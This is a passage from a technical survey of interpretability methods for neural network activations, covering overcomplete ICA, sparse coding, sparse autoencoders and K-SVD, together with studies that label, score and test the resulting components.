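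### Splitting the fourth-order cumulant

Most algorithms for overcomplete ICA work with the fourth-order cumulant of the whole activation. This is a table with four indices instead of a matrix's two. For centred data, its entry at (i, j, k, l) is

E[xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ] − E[xᵢxⱼ]E[xₖxₗ] − E[xᵢxₖ]E[xⱼxₗ] − E[xᵢxₗ]E[xⱼxₖ].

If the concepts are independent, this equals the sum over concepts c of κ₄(s_c)·A_ic·A_jc·A_kc·A_lc. Each concept adds the fourth tensor power of its direction, scaled by κ₄(s_c), and finding A means splitting the table into these terms. The split is usually unique if there aren't too many terms, unlike the split of a covariance matrix.

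Wang and Seigal use this in a two-step algorithm. They first decompose the fourth-order cumulant to get the non-Gaussian directions a. They then search the weighted sums of the covariance matrix and the matrices aaᵀ for one more matrix of the form bbᵀ. They tested the algorithm on artificial data, small image patches and measurements of proteins in cells.

Lieven De Lathauwer and colleagues published an earlier method, FOOBI ("fourth-order only blind identification"), in 2007. It rearranges the table into a d² × d² matrix whose columns are all weighted sums of the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ. It then searches all such sums for the rank-one matrices, which are the aᵢaᵢᵀ themselves. Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues found in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) that FOOBI worked well in practice, but criticized its heavy use of memory and computation. FOOBI's guarantee requires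 every coefficient to have positive excess kurtosis. An on-or-off concept meets this requirement if it is on in less than about 21% of inputs, so rare concepts would qualify but some common ones would not.

The order of the indices doesn't matter, so the table has d(d + 1)(d + 2)(d + 3)/24 distinct entries. For d = 768 that is about 14.6 billion, or 58 gigabytes in single precision. Storing FOOBI's matrix without using this symmetry takes 348 billion entries. The million activations contain only 768 million numbers, so sampling noise heavily affects most of the table.

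### A method that needs only covariance matrices

Podosinnikova and colleagues avoid the fourth-order table. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a random vector t, give each activation x the weight exp(t·x), and compute the weighted covariance matrix. If the concepts are independent, the result is ω₁a₁a₁ᵀ + … + ωₙaₙaₙᵀ, where the numbers ωᵢ depend on t.
2. Repeat this with more than n different vectors t. Together, the matrices span the same space as the aᵢaᵢᵀ.
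3. Within that space, consider the matrices B that have trace 1 and no negative eigenvalues. Pick a matrix G and find the B that maximizes the sum of the products of their entries. This is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization problem that standard methods solve reliably.
4. If the solution has the form aᵢaᵢᵀ, its leading eigenvector is a concept direction. Change G, or exclude the directions already found, and repeat.

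Step 3 can work because each aᵢaᵢᵀ is a corner of the set of allowed matrices, and a maximum of this kind lies at a corner. With too many concepts, the set gains corners that don't correspond to concepts. Podosinnikova and colleagues conjecture from their experiments that the method recovers a direction with high probability for up to d²/4 concepts, or about 147,000 for d = 768. They proved this only for somewhat fewer than 2d·log d random directions, or roughly 10,000 for the same d. The method can't recover the three concepts in a plane, because their matrices span all symmetric 2 × 2 matrices, so the restriction in step 3 excludes nothing.

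For 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, step 2 needs at least 16,384 matrices with 295,296 distinct entries each, or about 19 gigabytes, and step 3 must run at least once per concept. A large server could probably manage this. A million activations may not be enough, though, because the matrices must differ from one another in 16,384 independent ways that stand out from sampling noise. The weights make this harder. If t is short, all the weighted covariances are nearly the same, and if it is long, a few activations get almost all the weight. Errors can also build up, because one badly estimated direction can disturb the search for the rest.

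### Reconstruction ICA

Ordinary ICA keeps its components perpendicular after whitening, which limits their number to d. In 2011, Quoc Le and colleagues replaced that constraint with a penalty. Their method, reconstruction ICA, takes whitened activations z and looks for an n × d matrix W that minimizes the average of

log cosh(w₁·z) + … + log cosh(wₙ·z) + λ‖WᵀWz − z‖²,

where w₁, …, wₙ are the rows of W. The log-cosh terms favour sparse coefficients, and the last term penalizes W if its coefficients don't rebuild the activation. With n = d and a very large λ, this forces the rows to be perpendicular again. With n > d, they can't all be, but ordinary gradient methods still apply. *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning* (2013), which used the method on small photographs, compares it to a linear autoencoder.

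Reconstruction ICA scales much better than the cumulant methods, but no theorem guarantees that its rows are the concept directions. Its coefficients are still linear in the activation, so the d/n limit on explained variance applies to them.

No published study appears to have used overcomplete ICA on a language model's activations. Liu and Han list it as one of their next steps. Researchers who want more directions than dimensions use methods based on sparsity instead.

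### Sparsity in place of independence

Sparse coding assumes that each activation is a combination of only a few entries from a dictionary. A common version looks for the dictionary A and the coefficients s of every activation that minimize the total of

½‖x − As‖² + λ(|s₁| + … + |sₙ|),

with the columns of A held at length one. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second pushes coefficients to zero. A larger λ gives sparser coefficients and a worse reconstruction.

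Sparse coding is closely related to ICA. Podosinnikova and colleagues note that maximum-likelihood ICA becomes the same problem if the coefficients are assumed to be independent with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. In overcomplete ICA, the answer is unique because the coefficients are independent, and they need not be sparse, whereas sparse coding relies on the geometry of sparse combinations. If only one concept is ever active, the activations lie along n rays from the origin, and the directions are visible in a plot. If two are active at a time, the activations fill parts of planes, and each concept direction is where several of these planes meet. With many active concepts, the regions that the activations fill become so numerous and so large that they are hard to tell apart.

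Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied the idea to word vectors in 2018. According to Shi and colleagues, Arora's group showed that, under a simple model of text, the vector of a word with several meanings is close to a weighted sum of one vector per meaning, with more weight on the more frequent meanings. Arora's group then used sparse coding to recover the separate meanings.

Even with a known dictionary, finding the sparsest coefficients is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Standard algorithms do find them if the dictionary's largest overlap μ is small enough. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, quote the condition

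k < ½(1 + 1/μ),

where k is the number of active entries. With 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the Welch bound of 0.035 means that the guarantee covers at most 14 active concepts. Random directions have a largest overlap of about 0.22, which reduces this to two. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Valentin and colleagues call coherence a "blunt instrument" because a single bad pair determines it. In practice, sparse coding often succeeds far outside the guarantee.

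Learning the dictionary is even harder. Valentin and colleagues cite a lower bound on the number of samples needed, which grows with the square of the dictionary's size and with the noise-to-signal ratio. Going from 4,096 to 16,384 entries raises this bound sixteenfold.

### One pass or many

An SAE uses an encoder to compute all the coefficients at once, as ReLU(Wx + b), instead of solving a new optimization problem for each activation. A decoder then multiplies the coefficients by the dictionary. Gradient descent trains the encoder and decoder together, usually with the sparse-coding penalty or with a rule such as TopK, which keeps only the k largest coefficients.

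A single pass can miss a concept. In the earlier example of three concepts at 120° with strengths of 2, 1 and 0, projecting and zeroing negative values found only the first. Matching pursuit, an iterative method, recovers both active concepts from the same activation, (1.5, 0.87). It picks the first concept with strength 1.5 and subtracts its contribution, leaving (0, 0.87). This remainder points mostly along the second direction, so the next pick is the second concept, with strength 0.75. The next two picks add 0.375 to the first concept and 0.19 to the second. Each pair of picks adds a quarter as much as the previous pair, and the totals approach the correct strengths of 2 and 1.

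*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tested SAEs on artificial sparse features and found that, with enough entries, they recovered the true directions almost perfectly within a "Goldilocks zone" of penalties. With real activations, however, no one knows the true directions, so there is no direct way to tell whether a penalty is in that zone.

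The same paper cautions that a dictionary can describe structure in the text that training never taught the network to use. If the inputs to a layer are sparse combinations As, then multiplying them by any weight matrix M, even a random one, gives (MA)s, a sparse combination of new directions with the same coefficients.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic adopted SAEs in 2023 partly for their speed. A Stanford AI Lab summary also quotes their concern that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the network itself can't access. The network's layers process an activation with linear maps and simple nonlinearities, much as an SAE's encoder does. If only a long optimization can detect a concept, later layers may not be able to use it.

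### K-SVD at the scale of language models

K-SVD, an algorithm from 2006, learns a dictionary with repeated SVDs. It alternates between two steps:

1. With the dictionary fixed, find up to k coefficients for each activation, for example by matching pursuit.
2. Update the dictionary one entry at a time. Take the activations that use the entry, subtract the contributions of all the other entries, and replace the entry with the leading singular vector of what remains.

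The original algorithm is far too slow for language models. Valentin and colleagues made it practical by computing the overlaps between all dictionary entries in advance, updating many entries in parallel, and processing the data in batches of 65,536 activations. They fitted dictionaries of 4,096 and 16,384 entries to 2.6 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, allowing 20, 40 or 80 active entries per activation. With 4,096 entries and 20 active, a full run took about 8 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors, and they estimate that the original algorithm would have taken over 30 days.

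The speed depends heavily on the settings. Raising the number of active entries from 20 to 80 increased the time for one batch from 5 seconds to 338, so a run of 40 batches would take nearly four hours.

On SAEBench, a set of standard tests for dictionaries, DB-KSVD did better than a basic ReLU SAE on nearly everything except how well a language model could describe its entries. It was broadly level with newer kinds of SAE, again except for the descriptions. The results were similar for activations from an image model, DINOv2-B, with 4,096 entries and 32 active:

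| | SAE | DB-KSVD |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.794 | 0.817 |
| Detecting a class from one entry | 0.932 | 0.893 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.797 | 0.802 |

DB-KSVD's weak point was that many entries in its Gemma dictionaries were almost identical to another entry, which makes μ close to 1 and the recovery guarantee useless. Valentin and colleagues reduced this duplication by fitting a small group of entries first, then fitting larger groups to what the earlier groups left unexplained. This improved the descriptions, but replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions disrupted its predictions slightly more than before.

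Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different methods may score alike because both are close to the theoretical limit. The evidence for this is thin. Both methods minimize reconstruction error with few active entries, so they could have the same faults. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* showed that dictionaries that stay close to random directions score nearly as well as trained ones on several of these tests. Equal scores therefore don't show that two dictionaries contain the same directions, or that either contains the right ones.

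### Where SAEs fall short on planted directions

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested how close SAEs come to what is recoverable. They planted between 3,072 and 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time, and trained each method on a million artificial activations. They paired each learned dictionary entry with a planted direction, then scored the directions by their average cosine and the coefficients by their average correlation. They also recomputed the coefficients by keeping the SAE's dictionary and solving the sparse-coding problem for each activation. The table gives the results when all concepts were equally common, with the scores for the recomputed coefficients after the arrow.

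| Planted directions | ReLU SAE, directions | ReLU SAE, coefficients | TopK SAE, directions | TopK SAE, coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 → 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.86 → 0.95 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 → 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.61 → 0.67 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 → 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 → 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.02 → 0.02 |

With 3,072 directions, both SAEs found the right dictionary, and nearly all the remaining error came from the single-pass encoder. With 12,288 directions, the TopK SAE scored only a little above the 0.15 or so expected from random directions, and better coefficients could not have helped.

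Uneven concept frequencies usually lowered the scores. When a few concepts were much more common than the rest, the ReLU SAE's score for 3,072 directions fell from 0.98 to 0.33. However, the TopK SAE's score for 12,288 directions rose from 0.18 to 0.36.

Choi and colleagues' own method, ConSDL, recovered both the directions and the coefficients almost perfectly in all 16 settings they tried. For each batch of activations, it does the following:

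1. Solve the sparse-coding problem for each activation, with no negative coefficients, using 30 steps of a standard algorithm called FISTA.
2. Keep the entries with nonzero coefficients and refit the sizes of those coefficients without the penalty, because the penalty makes them too small.
3. Update the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error, with an extra penalty on similar entries that are active on the same input.

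So the SAEs' failures on these data weren't due to a lack of information in the million activations. But the data suited sparse coding, because they had no noise, the directions were random, and the concepts were active independently of one another.

### Whether separate runs agree

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn quite different dictionaries. An interesting entry in one dictionary may therefore reflect the starting point rather than the network.

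Choi and colleagues measured this on two image models, CLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2, and two language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, all with 768-dimensional activations. They trained each method three times in each of nine settings, with dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 entries, of which about 32 to 128 were active. They then scored the runs against each other in pairs, as they had scored learned dictionaries against planted ones. The last column shows the share of entries that are active at least occasionally and don't duplicate another.

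| Method | Agreement of directions | Agreement of coefficients | Usable entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.74 | 0.66 | 94% |
| TopK SAE | 0.73 | 0.69 | 99% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.68 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.53 | 0.51 | 100% |
| MP-SAE | 0.82 | 0.49 | 76% |
| iSAE | 0.77 | 0.43 | 98% |
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 | 100% |

MP-SAE uses matching pursuit as its encoder, and iSAE adds a penalty intended to make the coefficients easier to identify. ConSDL had the best average on both measures of agreement, but most of its advantage came from the image models. On Pythia-160M, its coefficients agreed only slightly better than those of the ReLU SAE (0.77 versus 0.76).

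On Pythia-160M with 12,288 dictionary entries, solving for the coefficients without refitting or the similarity penalty scored only 0.29 for directions, and 9,767 entries were never active. Refitting alone raised the score to 0.84 and brought all the entries into use, but left 3,191 duplicates. Adding the similarity penalty removed the duplicates and lowered the score to 0.81, so duplicates can make a dictionary seem more reproducible than it is.

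The extra work makes ConSDL about eleven times slower to train than a ReLU SAE at this size, at 10.5 microseconds per token compared with 1.0 on an H100 GPU. Training on the experiment's 500 million tokens takes about an hour and a half instead of eight minutes, not counting the time to run the language model. Using the trained dictionary also takes more computation, because each new activation needs its own optimization. Choi and colleagues didn't test models with billions of parameters.

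On the artificial data, methods whose runs agreed more tended to recover the planted directions better, with a correlation of 0.90 across methods and settings. But agreement between runs doesn't prove the directions are right, since a method can make the same mistake every time, as PCA and ICA sometimes do.

The number of reproducible entries also does not equal the number of concepts. On CLIP, ConSDL's largest dictionary had about 9,000 entries with an average cosine above 0.7 to their matches in other runs, and the ReLU SAE had about 4,000. Both figures far exceed the 1,536 entries that 768 concepts with two signs could account for. But one entry for golden retrievers in a small ConSDL dictionary corresponded to six in a large one, for features such as fur, tails and muzzles. Across the four models, 45% to 55% of the reproducible entries in the small dictionaries had at least two counterparts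 in the large ones. Some of these counterparts may be separate concepts in the network, while others may result from feature splitting.

### How far ICA components match SAE directions

ICA and SAEs make different assumptions, so agreement between them is better evidence than agreement between two runs of one method. Liu and Han compared each ICA component with every direction in a public SAE for the same layer and recorded the largest cosine, ignoring sign. Most components had a moderate match, and this was true at all depths of the three models. From the 50 components per model that they had sampled for labelling, they give the lowest, median and highest values:

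| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

A large SAE has so many directions that even a random vector will have some similarity to the nearest one. The nearest of 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.16, and the nearest of 16,000 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions about 0.09. The median matches are therefore far better than chance, but the lowest are not. Even so, the two methods rarely return the same direction. A cosine of 0.44 is an angle of 64°, and the closest match in the table is 41° away.

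Liu and Han also checked whether the nearest SAE entry was active on the token where the ICA component was strongest. It was inactive for the three components with the lowest cosines and active for the other six. But the cosine was a poor guide to how strongly the entry responded. A GPT-2 component for the word "after" had a cosine of only 0.44 with its nearest SAE entry, yet that entry was the most active of all on the component's top example. For the component with a cosine of 0.75, the nearest entry ranked fourteenth in activity.

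In a sentence about a visit to a bank, SAE entries in GPT-2 Small mostly peaked on single tokens, while several ICA components stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". Liu and Han suggest that ICA components track broader contexts. But part of the difference may arise because an ICA coefficient is a plain projection of the activation and includes all the interference, whereas an SAE's encoder sets weak responses to zero.

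A component that mixes several SAE directions would produce the same moderate cosines and broad responses. One could test for this by trying to rebuild each ICA component's writing direction from a few SAE directions. If three or four were enough for a component whose best match with a single SAE direction is 0.44, and random vectors needed many more, the component would probably be a mixture. Liu and Han compared each component only with single SAE directions, so their results don't show how many components are mixtures.

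## Labelling the components

PCA and ICA return unlabelled directions. A label such as "video-game discourse" is a guess about which inputs give a component a large coefficient, and researchers can test it.

### From examples to a label

Liu and Han describe a procedure for language models that deals with one end of a component at a time:

1. Collect the tokens with the strongest coefficients at that end, along with the text before them. Components that depend on long context need more of this text.
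2. Look at tokens with middling coefficients, at some near zero and at some from the opposite end.
3. Propose a short label that fits the strong examples but not the tokens near zero.
4. Write prompts that should activate the component and closely matched prompts that shouldn't. Run the model on both, and check that the component responds at the expected tokens and with the expected sign.
5. If the component seems to depend on context, remove earlier text piece by piece and see when the response disappears.
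6. Revise the label until it fits all the evidence, and record a level of confidence.

Liu and Han take the second step only when the pattern is unclear. Taking it every time is safer, because a component's strongest examples can show a clear pattern even when the component mixes concepts.

The label should rely only on text up to the token in question, because these models read from left to right. In one of Liu and Han's test paragraphs, the last "bank" is a river bank, but the words that show this come after it. The words just before it describe a bank with accounts and vaults, so components labelled "financial" and "investment" were among the strongest on that token. Someone who read the whole sentence might wrongly think those labels were mistaken.

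Labelling a component by the token that activates it most strongly can also make the label too narrow. One component in GPT-2 Small peaked near "to study" in a sentence about a woman arriving at the library to study. It also responded to a sentence about stopping at a bank and waiting in line to deposit a check. Liu and Han therefore describe it as tracking arrival or purpose rather than a particular word.

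### Why each end needs its own label

A component's sign is arbitrary, so a concept can appear at either end. The other end may hold a second concept or nothing recognizable.

Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, measured how often ICA components are one-sided. They ran ICA on 512-dimensional vectors from word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. They assigned each word to the component with the largest coefficient, ignoring sign, and called a component one-sided if more than 70% of its assigned words were at the same end. On average over several runs, they counted about 361 one-sided components and 161 spread-out ones, which they suspect are mostly noise. Anyone who looked only at the positive end of a one-sided component would have an even chance of missing its meaning.

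One simple solution is to include each component twice, once with its sign reversed, and label the two copies separately. *BrainExplore* (2025) describes doing this for PCA and ICA components of brain scans.

When both ends of a component have a clear meaning, the component may represent a single scale or two independent concepts, as in the earlier example of three concepts in a plane. If it is easy to write a text with both properties, they are probably separate concepts. The component's coefficient on such a text may be close to zero because the two contributions cancel.

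### How a mixture shows itself

Suppose a component's coefficient is s₁ + 0.5s₂, where each concept is independently on, with strength 1, in 1% of a million tokens. The coefficient then takes three positive values:

| Coefficient | Tokens | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100 | both concepts |
| 1 | 9,900 | only the first |
| 0.5 | 9,900 | only the second |

The 20 strongest examples would all contain both concepts, so a labeller would probably name the combination. Examples from the middle of the range would show that either concept is enough to activate the component. If the two concepts never occurred together, the strongest examples would contain only the first, and the second would appear only in weaker examples.

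Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in one coordinate of a language model's residual stream. Apostrophes made up a large share of the coordinate's strongest activations but explained very little of the variation among moderate and weak ones.

A label that lists unrelated things is another warning sign. Liu and Han labelled one GPT-2 component "Water, Removed" with high confidence. A second labeller shortened this to "water token" and rated the original label 8 out of 10. "Dead, Killed" is plausibly one idea, but "water" and "removed" have no obvious connection, so this component may well be a mixture that the shorter label hides.

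A component that mixes hundreds of concepts usually gets no label, because its coefficients are close to Gaussian and its strongest examples have nothing in common. This fits the earlier result that components with low excess kurtosis rarely received high-confidence labels.

### The ICA Lens audit

To find out how many components people can label, Liu and Han drew 50 at random from each of three models. They sampled only converged components, from all layers, including the fixed token vectors at the input. They labelled the end of each component that had the strongest single example.

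| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Liu and Han count 142 of the 150 components as having a usable label. Seven of those labels are low-confidence, which they define as explaining only part of a component's behaviour. Excluding these leaves 135 components, or 90%.

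Most of the labels describe local features of the text. Liu and Han classified 54 components as responding to particular words, 33 to short phrases and 11 to spelling or other surface features. Others responded to a topic, a position in the document or a more complicated pattern. One Gemma component responded when the text referred back to one of two alternatives just introduced.

A component in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, labelled "gaming language", shows how the prompt tests work. Liu and Han wrote two sentences in the jargon of online games and two with similar grammar about everyday life:

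| Part of the prompt | Coefficient | Rank among components |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't fight before dragon unless our jungler has Smite up" | +21.5 | 1 |
| "the healers get overwhelmed by the damage" | +16.4 | 1 |
| "Don't leave before dinner unless everyone has arrived" | +0.2 | 634 |
| "the team gets overwhelmed by the workload" | −0.3 | 471 |

The coefficient in the second prompt was measured at the word "by", which has nothing to do with games, so the component must respond to the context and not just to gaming words. The similar grammar also rules out sentence structure as the explanation. But the test doesn't show that the component is specific to video games, because neither control is about a similar topic, such as a football match or a battle, which would better test the limits of the label.

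A second expert then checked all 127 high-confidence labels by writing new pairs of prompts and scoring each label from 0 to 10. The expert fully supported 121 labels and partly supported the other six, and gave 112 labels a score of at least 8.

The second auditor also made many labels more precise. For example, "Scientific research, Citation" was narrowed to the final period after a title in a scientific reference. The new label may still not be quite right, because in the first round this component was the strongest of all on "Smith, J., & Lee, K. (2021).", which has no title. Liu and Han call their labels working hypotheses, which seems appropriate.

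### What the audit lacks

Liu and Han labelled only ICA components, not principal components, random directions or SAE directions, so there is no baseline for the 142 out of 150. A patient labeller may find some pattern in almost any set of examples, and without random directions in the sample, we can't tell how often that happens. The audit therefore shows that people can describe most ICA components, but not that ICA components are easier to describe than other directions.

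The second audit wasn't fully independent either. The auditor saw the original label before writing the prompts, and checked only labels already rated high confidence. Having two people label the same components without seeing each other's work would give better evidence.

The prompts also show only that texts matching the label activate the component, not that the label covers most of the texts that activate it. Testing coverage requires using the label to predict the component's coefficients on ordinary text.

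A stronger study would mix components from ICA, PCA and SAEs with random directions, hide where each came from, and give them all to the same labellers.

### Automated scores

Language models can do the labelling and the prediction, which makes it possible to compare many more directions. Cunningham and colleagues used a method that OpenAI researchers had introduced earlier in 2023:

1. Measure a direction's activation on every token of 50,000 text fragments, each 64 tokens long, and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
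2. Take the 20 fragments with the strongest activations, show five of them to GPT-4, and ask what the direction responds to.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and have it predict the activations on five other strong fragments and five random ones.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the score.

A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction. The first five entries of one SAE dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The entry described as responding mainly to the number 5 scored highest, and the one described as responding to "actions performed by a subject or object" scored lowest.

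Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 SAE directions per layer with principal components, ICA components, random directions and the original coordinates of the residual stream. SAE directions scored far higher than the rest in the early layers. ICA was the best of the alternatives and scored about the same as the SAE in layer 4. In the final layer, the SAE had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that either SAEs or the scoring method may work less well in later layers. Directions there may be more complex and better described by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them.

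Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether the SAE's lead came from the scoring method. Using only random fragments in the third step lowered all the scores, but the SAE stayed ahead, especially in early layers. An SAE entry is inactive on most tokens, while a PCA or ICA component nearly always has some nonzero value, which might make the component harder to predict. They therefore let only a fixed number of PCA or ICA components be active on each token, to match the SAE. This difference in sparsity explained only a small part of the SAE's lead.

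Liu and Han criticized this comparison in 2026 for using an unoptimized FastICA program, which may have fitted the activations poorly. A shortage of data is a less likely problem, since Cunningham and colleagues used about four million activations for a layer with 512 dimensions.

The treatment of signs may also have lowered ICA's scores. Cunningham and colleagues describe a PCA direction as active on only one side. If they treated ICA components the same way, about half of the one-sided components would have been scored on the side with little or no activity.

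These are good reasons to doubt the size of the SAE's lead. But Liu and Han didn't repeat the automated scoring with their own ICA fit, so it is still unknown whether a well-fitted ICA would match SAEs in early layers.

High automated scores also don't guarantee that a direction is a concept, as the near-random dictionaries described earlier showed. The labels themselves can be wrong too. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts labels for public SAEs, described one Gemma entry as "positive affirmations and encouragement". Liu and Han tested it on three cheerful sentences:

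| Sentence | Activation |
|---|---|
| A woman who loves books, travel, beauty and cheese | 99.5 |
| The same sentence about a man | 77.0 |
| A man who loves cars, football and video games | 40.75 |

They concluded that the entry is closer to a gendered narrative than to encouragement. Changing the interests lowered the activation more than changing the person's gender did, so "female character" alone would also be an incomplete label.

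### Word-intruder tests

Researchers can also test a component without labelling it, by checking whether its strongest examples belong together. In a word-intruder test, a person sees four words from one end of a component and one word from elsewhere, and tries to pick out the odd one. Musil and Mareček ran this test with three annotators on both ends of 512 ICA components and the 512 original word2vec coordinates. They took each intruder from the strongest words of another randomly chosen component.

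The version published in 2024 includes PCA and also reports how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did on the test. The table shows how many of the 1,024 ends passed.

| Judge | Original coordinates | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 317 | not tested | 426 |
| GPT-3.5 | 292 | 274 | 467 |
| GPT-4 | 273 | not tested | 524 |

People found the intruder for 42% of the ICA ends; guessing would have found it for 20%. If they always succeeded on meaningful ends and guessed on the rest, about 27% of the ends were meaningful. If each component has at most one meaningful end, just over half of the components have one. The same calculation gives about a quarter for the original coordinates. All three people agreed on the correct intruder for 190 ICA ends. For the original coordinates, they agreed on the correct intruder for only 90 ends and on a wrong word for 120.

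The rows for people and language models aren't directly comparable. GPT-3.5 tended to choose words in certain positions, so Musil and Mareček repeated each question with the words in five different orders and required at least three correct answers. Random guessing would pass this test about 6% of the time.

PCA scored slightly below the original coordinates. Musil and Mareček suggest this is because PCA puts as much information as possible into its first components and leaves mostly noise in the others. Their comparison of ICA and PCA is the clearest evidence here that ICA components are easier to interpret, because it used the same vectors and the same test for both. But each word had a single fixed vector, so the result may not carry over to activations that depend on context.

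The choice of intruder affects how hard the test is. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) describes a stricter rule, in which the intruder must rank in the bottom half of the component being tested and in the top 10% of another. This prevents an intruder from fitting in by accident. The paper also uses a score based on whether the vectors of the top words are closer to each other than to the intruder's. This takes less work than using a judge, but it doesn't measure whether a person would see a common meaning in the words.

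### People judging concepts in images

For image models, the main alternative to PCA in studies with people has been non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). It approximates X by a product of two smaller matrices, one of coefficients and one of directions, and allows no negative numbers in either. Components therefore can't cancel each other, and each has only one end to label. NMF needs non-negative activations, which many image classifiers produce but the residual stream of a language model doesn't.

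Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, compared PCA, NMF and clustering in a study with 157 participants. Each participant saw a picture with one region highlighted and five candidate concepts from the same class, each illustrated by example images. Participants had to choose the concept that matched the region, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

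| Classifier and pictures | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, general photographs | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, general photographs | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA in all three settings (p < 0.001), but beat clustering significantly only with Inception-V3. PCA best preserved the classifier's predictions but was the hardest method for people to use.

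With ResNet50 on general photographs, participants who saw PCA concepts were right half as often as those who saw NMF concepts, but reported about the same confidence (78.3% and 77.7%). A labeller's confidence is therefore weak evidence that a label is right, and so are the confidence ratings in Liu and Han's audit.

The comparison may have been somewhat unfair to PCA. Zhang and colleagues illustrated each concept with the images that scored highest on it, so participants apparently saw only one end of each principal component. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a task that avoids this problem by showing people reference images from both ends and asking which new image belongs with the positive ones.

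*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) compared the same three methods without new human tests. It measured how much the directions changed when concepts were extracted from different subsets of the images. On ResNet50, the instability score was 0.38 for PCA, 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for clustering, but PCA had the smallest reconstruction error. Some of PCA's instability may come from its arbitrary signs, unless the researchers corrected for these when matching directions.

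Fel and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues and *CRAFT* (2022) as evidence that people find NMF easier to understand. CRAFT is a method that chose NMF over SVD and ICA partly because earlier work had found NMF's concepts meaningful to people. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Fel and colleagues tested ICA, so their results don't show whether NMF is easier to interpret than ICA.

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) later compared SAEs with ICA, as well as with PCA and NMF. It used vectors from AlphaEarth, a model that summarizes a year of satellite images as 64 numbers for each ten-metre square of land. The SAEs rebuilt these vectors more accurately than the other methods did with the same number of active coefficients. However, the classical methods had to use the same few components for every square, as fixed PCA did in the earlier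 comparison.

Neither people nor language models can easily interpret a satellite pixel, so Benson and colleagues took labels from existing maps. They sorted the maps' classes into 20 groups, such as water and cropland. A direction matched a group if its coefficient separated one of the group's classes from other pixels with a score of at least 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The original 64 coordinates matched a median of 12 groups. 88% of the SAE entries matched at most one group, but most matched none, so these maps gave them no label.

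An SAE with fixed random directions gave similarly low counts, so sparsity is enough to produce them. An entry that is active only on pixels of one class scores 0.5 plus half the fraction of that class on which it is active. To reach 0.65, it must be active on at least 30% of the class. With 1,024 entries and about 16 active per pixel, the average entry is active on only 1.6% of pixels, so most entries can't match a common class, whatever their directions. The trained SAEs differed from the random one mainly in reconstruction, leaving about an eighth as much variance unexplained.

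## Testing components on known concepts and by intervention

A label such as "video-game discourse" describes the inputs that give a component a large coefficient, but it doesn't show that the network uses that coefficient. Later layers respond to an activation only through their own reading directions. If a component's writing direction is perpendicular to all of those reading directions, removing the component has little or no effect on the output, however accurate its label is.

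Besides labelling components, researchers test them by probing and by intervention. Probing checks whether a few components are enough to predict a concept that people have already labelled in the data. Intervention means removing or changing components and measuring the effect. Probing alone can't show that the network uses those components, because the probe is a separate classifier trained by the researcher.

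### Sparse probing

*SAEBench*, the set of standard tests for dictionaries, includes a test called sparse probing. One of its datasets is AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by subject. Liu and Han describe how the test works for the subject "World":

1. Run the model on each article and compute every component's coefficient on every token, leaving out special tokens.
2. Average each component's coefficients over the article, which gives one number per component.
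3. On the training articles, rank the components by how much their averages differ between "World" articles and the rest.
4. Train a linear classifier on only the top k components.
5. Measure its accuracy on new articles.

Liu and Han split each PCA or ICA coefficient s into max(s, 0) and max(−s, 0) so that the classifier can use a component's positive and negative values separately.

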